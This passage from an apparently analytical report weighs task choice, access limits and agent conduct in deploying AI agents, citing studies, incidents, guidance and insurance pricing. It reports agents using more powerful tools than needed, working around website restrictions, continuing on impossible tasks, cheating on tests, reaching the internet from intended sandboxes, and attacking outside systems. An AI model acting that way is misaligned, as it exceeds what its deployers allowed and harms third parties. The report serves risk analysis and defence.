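For every run, the researchers would record whether the agent attempted something harmful, whether the attempt took effect, what loss remained after recovery and whether the agent finished the task. They would need to record attempts separately because narrow access that blocks a deletion reduces harm by design, as it did in Wang and colleagues' controls. The number of attempts could still rise, fall or stay the same, which would show whether access changes the agent's conduct or only blocks some of its actions.

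The test for a combined effect compares what broader access does to two tasks. If R is the harm rate:

Combined effect = [R(task 2, broad) − R(task 2, narrow)] − [R(task 1, broad) − R(task 1, narrow)]

In the invented table used earlier, the combined effect is 19 − 1 = 18 percentage points. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error would be about 4 points, so an effect of that size would be easy to detect. Differences in rare accidents are harder to detect, since telling a 1% harm rate from a 2% one would take about 2,300 runs of each.

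Building an environment in which 20 different jobs can all go wrong naturally is a bigger obstacle than money. Running every version of Wang and colleagues' replications three times, roughly 1,200 short sessions per model, cost $0.54 with GPT-5.6-luna and $46.76 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, 8,000 sessions would cost about $4 and $300 respectively, though realistic tasks would take longer.

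The closest study so far is *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026), which covers 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each, the agent has an ordinary task, but the content it reads contains an attacker's instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded the agent's next request and submitted that exact request under four credential settings. One was broad, and the other three limited the agent to the actions and files its task required.

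Five small models made 2,054 out-of-scope requests. With the broad credential, 1,649 of them took effect, making up between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. None took effect with any of the limited credentials, and the system never refused a request that the task allowed. The other 405 requests failed even with broad access, for example because something else went wrong with the call, so their failure should not be credited to the limited credentials.

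This clearly shows that the same choice can be harmless or harmful depending on access. As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, the zero is what a correctly enforced limit should produce. A more important limitation is that all 2,054 requests came from agents that had already read an attacker's text, so the counts cover attacks and not honest mistakes. Hagverdiyev also ran 16 of the scenarios with ordinary content in place of the attack, but reports only one harmful action, too few to show how access affects honest mistakes. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and the limited credential allowed both payments because each was within the task.

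Several other studies include part of the missing design. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) crosses tasks with settings, but has only 80 runs and eight tasks, six of which are attacks. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a model the same prompts with and without working tools, but only for transferring money. *ScopeBench* (2026) runs 30 security-testing tasks with and without a stated scope, which varies the instructions but not the access.

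*PRISM* (2026) offers a way to find the minimum access for a task, which the crossed experiment would need. It removes tools from an agent and measures how often the agent still succeeds. One assistant had 47 tools and had to find a failed software release in the logs and report it. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. The assistant used the command line in 31% of runs, but removing it made no real difference because the assistant could read the same logs another way. A company that set permissions based on the tools the agent had used would have kept the command line, which is the more dangerous tool. However, *PRISM* measures success, not harm.

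Hagverdiyev's method also can't show how access affects an agent's choices, because it holds the choice fixed. After a refusal, each agent got one further decision, and none of those decisions did harm. But one decision is a short test, and the models were small. Real agents may try many times, and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that failed tool calls make many agents more likely to choose broader tools than their task needs.

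## Do access limits hold while agents work?

An access limit protects a deployer only if the agent's actual access matches the access the deployer meant to give it. The two can diverge while the agent works. The deployer may misjudge what the job needs, and an agent with several suitable tools may pick the most powerful one. People may approve whatever the agent asks for. If the limit makes the job impossible, the agent may keep trying until it finds a way around it.

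### Working out permissions from the task

Companies have seldom applied least privilege to individual tasks, because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions with every assignment. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is feasible for agents. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can read, so a company can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential the company withheld, but the agent may still find another one, as PocketOS's agent did.

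In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a language model decided which permissions a set of invented office tasks needed. On 60 examples, its agreement with human labels was 0.917 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attributed ten of the 20 disagreements to human mistakes. After they corrected those, the remaining error was refusing a permission that the task needed, at a rate of 4.4%. If the model wrongly refuses each needed permission 4.4% of the time, independently of the others, a task that needs ten permissions has a 36% chance of lacking at least one.

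The opposite error is giving an agent too much access. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an action exceeds what the user's task needs. The system caught about 93% of excessive actions, and about 93% of the actions it flagged were excessive.

Models often grant both too little access and too much. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions the work required and also granted unused or sensitive ones. A company can't fix this by making the model stricter overall, because it would then wrongly refuse more often.

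The minimum-access argument favors the set of permissions that could do the least damage, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have several minimal sets and that no standard rule chooses between them. To arrange a meeting, for example, an agent might need either to read everyone's calendar or to email everyone and ask. Neither set of permissions contains the other, and they expose different things. Risk scales don't settle the choice. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request data or actions) and one that reaches 11.

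The access an agent needs also changes during a job. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to change a timeout in one file and then make the same change in a second. A fixed allowlist leaves both files open for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, opens the second file when the agent needs it and closes it afterwards. But the agent can request only access that somebody declared at the start, so although PORTICO shortens how long access lasts, somebody still has to foresee what access the job will need.

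*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a stricter system that permits only the operations that the task's wording implies. If the request refers to something the agent has to look up, the agent must fill in that detail before it submits the task. Otherwise the system blocks the call, and the user may have to authorize it. This keeps access tightly limited but causes more interruptions. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

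Defenders of the access view could reply that a company can find the right permissions by testing. In *Aletheia* (2026), a coding agent does the same task twice from the same starting files, the second time with one permission removed. If the result still passes the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. This works well for recurring jobs but is less reliable for rare needs, because a permission needed in one job out of 50 has an 82% chance of looking unnecessary in tests on ten jobs. For open-ended work, the limit will therefore be an estimate that withholds some permissions the agent needs and grants some it doesn't. Such a limit still caps the damage, though at a higher level than the company intended.

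### Agents that use more power than they need

Even with a sensible limit, an agent may have several tools that would do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested which ones agents pick in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broader ones, any of which can finish the task alone. In one scenario, an agent recording an employee's new manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, skipping the checks. The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works, so an agent never needs a broader tool.

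Six of the 11 models each used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the narrow ones. Failures of the narrow tools were a large part of the reason. GPT-5.2 did this in 53 scenarios: in five it started with the broader tool, in 13 it switched after one narrow tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using broader tools prematurely. After one small model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its premature use of broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since a task like updating a personnel record isn't harmful in itself.

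The models in that study had to infer each tool's power from its description. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models with labels such as "administer, cost 8/10" added to the tools. It also tested an instruction to prefer minimum permissions and to retry at the same level after a failure. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the large model with the most room to improve.

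| Information given to the model | Used a broader tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved premature use, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried the three narrow tools first, but still used a broader one after each had failed once. The instruction reduced premature use more, probably because it told the model to retry. Labels in the same format that listed response times instead of power didn't reduce premature use for any model, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

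Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a broader tool in only 8% of scenarios without any help, but it also finished only 20% of the tasks. In most scenarios it tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but less useful than retrying.

Training aimed at this habit has helped small models. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that such training cut premature use by Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarizes work by Tu and Tu that reduced a small model's excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79% on a different test.

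The obvious remedy is to remove the broader tools. Someone had authorized all six tools in these scenarios, whereas a deployer following least privilege would have authorized three at most. The access limits held, so the largest possible loss was still what the deployer had set. Removing tools works less well when a job needs a powerful tool at one step and a modest one at the next, such as restructuring a table and then correcting a single record. The powerful tool then has to be available for at least part of the run, and how often the agent uses it unnecessarily affects how much harm its mistakes do.

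### How readily people approve

An approval gate limits an agent only if the person reviewing requests refuses the bad ones. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most approval requests in Claude Code with "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each tool call. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), contains the best public data on how people respond to approval requests.

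Users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read some things closely. But someone may reject a plan only because they want a different feature, so the two rates may not measure the same kind of care.

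A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone.

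The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. They may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer looking after a live database would probably do better, but would have to do far better to make the approval step dependable.

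Data from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Users also loosen the limits. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all approvals, so the company's policy may describe an approval step that these sessions no longer have.

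None of this applies to access limits that work without anyone's attention. A read-only credential blocks the fiftieth attempt at a deletion just as it blocked the first. A sandbox can also make many approvals unnecessary, because actions inside it can't reach anything important. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that somebody has to configure each new capability.

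Auto mode needs less upkeep but gives weaker assurance because, unlike a fixed check such as Progent's, it relies on a model's judgment. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice makes sense only if reviewers give requests more attention than the testers gave theirs.

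### When the limit makes the task impossible

A narrow limit can leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the scope its operator had allowed. According to the original reports, the agent couldn't complete its task within that scope in six incidents, while the task was possible in three. The reports didn't settle the question for nine others, and the remaining four didn't fit either description.

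In 13 incidents, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help. Five reports don't mention stopping, and the other four are more varied. Google's Gemini, for example, stopped in all three of its intrusions once it recognized that the target was real.

In 19 of the 22 incidents, an environment meant to be isolated had open internet access, sometimes along with another weakness. This is the most direct evidence that an agent's actual access can differ from its intended access. Like other incident records, the audit can't show how often sandboxes fail. Nearly all the incidents also happened during testing or training, where developers give agents unusually hard or aggressive tasks, and only the Replit deletion happened in ordinary deployment.

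Sandboxes with no such gaps may hold much better. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that models did use misconfigurations, but never compromised outside systems by doing so.

Bouke's model shows why an impossible task is dangerous. On each attempt, let s be the chance that the agent finishes the task properly, g the chance that it stops safely, and e the chance that it does something out of scope that takes effect. If none of these happens, it tries again. With no limit on attempts and no monitor to stop the agent:

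Chance of an out-of-scope effect = e / (s + g + e)

As in the expected-loss formula, e is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it takes effect. Some invented rates show how the terms interact:

| Situation | s | g | e | Chance of an out-of-scope effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible task | 20% | 1% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Impossible task | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Impossible task, limit fails half as often | 0% | 1% | 0.25% | 20% |
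| Impossible task, agent stops more readily | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 4.8% |

The agent is no more reckless on any single attempt at the impossible task, but it makes many more attempts. For the same reason, repairing half the gaps in the limit helps less than expected. Capping the agent at ten attempts would reduce the 33% to about 4.7%. These figures assume that the rates stay constant, which is doubtful because a refusal may change what the agent tries next.

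The best-documented case is the OpenAI incident in which agents coordinated on a message board and some attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one, assuming both percentages refer to the same set of tasks. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible.

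An agent may take unsanctioned actions if it believes its task is impossible, even if a solution exists. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The Institute reported that in some runs a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed. Bouke counts this exercise among the six impossible tasks, though the Institute's wording suggests that a solution did exist.

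Experiments confirm that many agents don't stop on their own. Bouke cites FeasiGen, a benchmark that removes a tool its tasks need. Nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of its 1,036 impossible tasks. In another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a person. The flag gave the model another way to end the job, but no further access to the code or the tests.

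The best reply in defense of the access view is that when a limit holds, an agent that keeps trying mostly wastes time and money. *Permission Denied* (2026) put 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Under the strictest, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by up to 167%. Blocked agents tended to carry on until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. The researchers checked which tasks were still solvable to separate the agents' own failures from those the policy made unavoidable.

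Real websites are a harder case because their owners set many of the restrictions and an agent's deployer can't test them all. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on live websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude worked around a restriction, and in others it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact from the cases it had identified and notified each agency involved.

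Those cases involve two different failures. Working around a restriction means that the limit didn't hold, while submitting a form may require no more access than any visitor to the site has. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily judge how many of the tasks had a permitted solution. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That deals with both failures but makes the tests less realistic.

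### Where the fault lies in an impossible task

Some tasks are impossible whatever the agent's access. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the agent's instructions, so no permission would let it satisfy both. Other tasks fail because the agent lacks access it needs, as when a deployer forgets to let an invoice agent read purchase orders. Granting that permission solves the problem and adds little risk.

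The remaining cases are mismatches between the task and the agent's access. A company may have good reason to keep an agent out of the live database and good reason to want the totals in that database corrected, but it can't assign the correction to an agent without access. It can change either the task or the access, and the conflict alone isn't enough to determine which to change.

Mismatch is also the best general description of Bouke's six incidents, though the mismatch was often between the task and its environment and had little to do with permissions. In one incident, the target of the exercise had expired after 24 hours. In another, the model had broken its own target. A task can therefore become impossible during the run, which checking permissions beforehand would not reveal.

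The mismatch explains why the agent couldn't finish, but harm also required the agent to continue and the environment to allow its actions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to stop, but the command meant to abort the task failed because of a misconfiguration. It then tried to give up seven more times. A clearer task or tighter permissions would not have given it a working way to stop.

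## Deciding what an agent may do and with what access

When a task and an agent's access don't match, a company has to change one of them, preferably before the agent starts work. Government agencies and cloud providers now publish advice on how to decide. Most of it covers both, but offers little guidance for cases where the task and the access lead to different conclusions.

### What the guidance covers

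Singapore's IMDA framework has the longest list of factors, treating risk as a function of impact and likelihood and giving five factors that affect each. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts individual actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions go ahead with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends limiting both the agent's tasks and its access.

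| Guidance | What it asks about the task | What it asks about access | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | How much error the use case tolerates, how many important processes depend on it, how complex the task is | Whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can write as well as read, how many kinds of action it can take | Risk depends on impact and likelihood, but there are no weights |
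| AWS | The impact and reversibility of each action | Least privilege for every agent, with temporary credentials and a ceiling on permissions | The tier decides who approves an action, and separate advice covers permissions |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Whether the task is low-risk and non-sensitive | Whether the access is broad or unrestricted | The task must be low-risk and the access must be narrow |

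Some of IMDA's factors fit neither column, such as how freely the agent plans its own steps and whether an outside company runs it. IMDA lists access to outside systems under both impact and likelihood. Giving an agent this access can raise the impact, because the agent could leak data or disrupt other companies' services, and the likelihood, because the agent is more exposed to prompt injection.

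In IMDA's framework, a company first decides whether the use case suits an agent, then limits the agent's tools and autonomy, and finally judges whether it can accept the residual risk. But the framework can't be used to rank a simple task that involves medical records against a complicated one that involves only public data, so each company has to make that comparison itself.

IMDA describes how Dayos, which sells workflow automation, decided which IT support tickets an agent could handle. The company scored every type of ticket on how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now works without an engineer on password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up about 60% of tickets. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it.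 The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

These tiers are easy to apply, but they rely on people classifying the tickets correctly. Dayos, for example, treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing access that the agent should not have granted doesn't undo what the person read in the meantime.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends classifying a request by the kind of operation, the resource it affects and signals such as an unusual time of day. This is less vague than labels like "fix this bug". Deleting a table, for example, could then require approval in the live database but not in a test copy. AWS also warns against leaving the classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could manipulate both.

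However, AWS's two pages on approvals give conflicting advice about minor changes. Suppose an agent corrects a typo in a customer's address. Under the three tiers on one page, the agent could go ahead because the change is low-risk and reversible. The other page recommends that one person approve even low-risk writes. A company that followed the stricter advice might send its reviewers hundreds of harmless edits.

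The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". This seems to support the access view, but they also restrict the task. Both positions can hold if the worst possible outcome depends on the agent's privileges, and whether the company has a good reason to risk it depends on the task.

One of their examples shows why a company needs to limit both an agent's tasks and its access. An agent that installs software updates has permission to write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators might need. The company had approved the agent for updates, but nothing confined it to that job. Approving a task offers little protection unless the agent's access is limited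 to what the task requires.

Whether an action is low-risk is also hard to judge in advance. Under the guidance, organizations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set the thresholds themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Most people would probably have called a request involving a waiting list low-risk.

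In the US, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the initiative addresses security, identity and how agents work with other systems. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST planned to publish guidance over the following months. The priorities announced at the launch, which concern how agents connect and identify themselves, are closer to access than to the choice of task.

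### Two agents with the same error rate

A calculation can show what the guidance leaves open. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A company's database agent makes 2,000 runs a month and attempts a harmful deletion in ten of them (0.5%). Each completed deletion costs $40,000 if nobody can recover the data. The company can give the agent scoped credentials, which limit it to the records it needs for its job and stop 90% of the harmful attempts. The company can also keep backups, which recover 95% of the loss.

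| Safeguards | Harmful deletions per month | Loss from each | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Scoped credentials | 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Backups | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The value of a safeguard depends on which others the company already has. Backups save $380,000 a month if the agent has broad credentials, but only $38,000 if it has scoped ones. If backups cost $45,000 a month, they would be well worth buying for an agent with broad credentials, but would cost more than they save for one with scoped credentials. A company that evaluates each safeguard separately could easily pay for more protection than it needs.

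The 0.5% would also be an estimate. If the company counted ten attempts in one month, the true monthly average could plausibly be from about 5 to 18. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the budget but doesn't affect the ranking, because all four losses rise and fall together.

The $2,000 figure is the most fragile because it assumes that the deletions that get past the credentials are as easy to recover from as the others. That may not hold if the same credential also lets the agent delete the backups. In the worst case, the one deletion that gets through each month destroys the backups too, and the loss is $40,000, the same as if the company had made no backups.

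More generally, let q be the share of successful deletions that also destroy the backups:

Expected monthly loss = $2,000 + $38,000 × q

Even if q is only 10%, the expected loss is $5,800, nearly three times the original estimate. PocketOS's backups had this weakness. A company can check for it by building a test copy of the whole system and trying to delete the backups there with the agent's credential.

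The agent's conduct can cause the same problem even when its own credential can't reach the backups. In the example, the scoped credentials block nine attempts a month. Suppose that after one blocked attempt, the agent finds an administrator's key and uses it to delete the data and the backups. That adds $40,000 to the $2,000 the company expected to lose, so the true figure is $42,000.

Another agent sends customers refunds by bank transfer. It also makes 2,000 runs a month with an error rate of 0.5%, so it sends ten wrong refunds. The payment system caps each refund at $200, and the company never recovers the money. If every wrong refund is for the full $200, the expected loss is $2,000 a month, the same as for the database agent with both safeguards.

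This loss is much harder to reduce. A $100 cap would block valid refunds above that amount, and backups can't retrieve a bank transfer. A more careful agent would make fewer mistakes, but probably still some. The company can remove the remaining risk only by changing the task or taking it away from the agent.

The company could change the task by having the agent issue store credit, which the company can cancel until the customer spends it. That won't work for customers who are entitled to their money back. The company could also have an employee check every refund. At two minutes each and $40 an hour, checking 2,000 refunds would cost about $2,700 a month, more than the mistakes cost. Having employees issue the refunds themselves would cost at least as much if it took them as long, and they would also make some mistakes. On these numbers, the company should probably accept the loss.

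A wrong refund costs the company money, but an agent that wrongly closes a customer's account could leave that customer unable to pay rent. The company's own losses would then be a poor measure of the risk, so it might decide differently about what the agent may do.

### How insurers would price the risk

Insurers also have to combine task and access, because they need a single price. At present, most of them don't price agent risk separately. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of it sits inside existing policies for cyberattacks and for professional and general liability, which may not mention agents at all. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, so he has an interest in seeing this market grow, but the proposal is useful because it is explicit:

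Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Trout and colleagues would estimate probability by testing the customer's own system under realistic conditions, because records of past losses are scarce and quickly go out of date. They would estimate how severe an incident could be by having testers try to make the agent do as much damage as possible.

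The remaining terms adjust the price. System specification covers the agent's autonomy, human oversight and safeguards such as access controls and the ability to roll back changes. Sector reflects the agent's industry, since a mistake in financial services can bring regulatory action as well as direct losses. Accumulation loading covers the chance that one fault causes claims from many customers at once, which matters because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

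The task affects severity and sector, while access mostly affects system specification. Trout and colleagues compare an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarizes a law firm's internal documents. Even if both use the same model and safeguards, an insurer should price their coverage very differently.

The formula can give the same premium to agents that could lose very different amounts in a single action. The two invented agents each have an expected loss of $2,000 a month, so with a 20% profit margin and no other adjustments, the premium for either would be $2,500. But the refund agent can't lose more than $200 on one refund, while a single deletion by the database agent costs $40,000 if the backups fail. An insurer would find this difference only if its testers checked whether the database agent could reach the backups.

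The insurer could also count a safeguard twice. If it tests the database agent with its scoped credentials, the measured probability already reflects them, and a further discount for access controls would make the premium too low. Trout and colleagues intend the adjustment for features that are associated with lower risk but whose effect is hard to measure, so an insurer would need to keep those features separate from the ones it has tested.

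Insurance discounts may also be too small to change what companies do. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have offered up to about 40%. In the invented example, scoped credentials cut the expected loss by 90%, so a 25% discount would pass on only a fraction of that saving.

The hardest part may be deciding what the insurance policy covers. Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach for now is to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, because one such failure could affect many customers at once. They concede that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell a hallucination from a customer's setup mistake. If an agent deletes the wrong table, the company's payout could depend on whether the insurer blames the model or the access configuration. A company that buys this kind of policy should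 keep detailed logs and ask how the insurer would classify an ordinary mistake.

### An order of decisions

The guidance and the two examples suggest asking four questions in this order:

1. Should an agent do this task at all?
2. What is the minimum access it needs?
3. Which of its possible mistakes can the company make recoverable?
4. Which of the remaining actions should wait for a person's approval?

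Defining the task comes first because the minimum access an agent needs depends on what it has to do. The task may also not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering whether to reduce or drop a low-value process, and IMDA notes that a fixed workflow suits some jobs better. If the database agent's job is to remove accounts inactive for two years, a short script could do it the same way every time.

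A company can also give an agent the useful part of a task and withhold the dangerous part. At Bank of Singapore, agents read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on where the clients' wealth came from, but people check the memo and make the decisions. The choice of what to delegate matters most for decisions about people, which the EU AI Act classifies by purpose.

At the second step, the company can often use facts about the task to set the limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, gives its payroll agent a new authorization every month that specifies which employee records it may use, sets the rules for expense claims, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The cap would stop the agent from paying everyone twice, but not from paying a small false expense claim that meets the rules.

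IMDA adds that a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the user has. If the agent will read text from strangers, the company should also check the agent's access against a test such as the Rule of Two. Sometimes even the minimum access is too dangerous, and the company has to change the task.

Recovery comes before approval because it reduces the number of actions people need to review. Once the database agent's deletions are recoverable, nobody has to approve each one, although somebody still has to notice mistakes in time. At this stage, the company should put the backups out of the agent's reach and practice restoring them. This step achieves very little for the refund agent, which is a sign that the company needs to reconsider that task.

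Only the few actions that are both serious and hard to reverse then need approval. People approve most of what they see, so the queue should be short. If only 40 of the database agent's 2,000 runs would delete more than 100 records, a reviewer can look at those 40 properly. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action.

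These steps don't fully address how the agent behaves, so the company should test it with the exact access it will have, including on tasks it can't finish. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They also advise starting with little access and autonomy, gradually adding more, and withdrawing it after failures. The company should log blocked attempts as well as successful ones, because a rise in blocked attempts may be the first sign that the agent is looking for a way around its limits.

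A company that relied on any one of the three views would end this process too soon. If it looked only at the task, it might refuse to give an agent access to the customer database because deleting records is dangerous. It would then give up a useful agent, even though two ordinary safeguards could cut the expected loss from $400,000 to $2,000 a month. Or it might approve a routine job in a test system, as PocketOS did, without checking which credentials the agent could find.

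A company that looked only at access might give the database agent scoped credentials and stop there, leaving an expected loss of $40,000 a month that backups could reduce to $2,000. It would set the $200 cap on the refund agent but might never ask whether customers could take store credit instead. It could also approve an agent that ranks job applicants, because the agent only needs to read documents.

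A company that focused on the agent's conduct might test several models and choose one that attempts harmful deletions in 0.05% of runs instead of 0.5%. That would cut the expected loss to $40,000, the same as with scoped credentials. But the company would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, and each deletion that got through would still cost $40,000.
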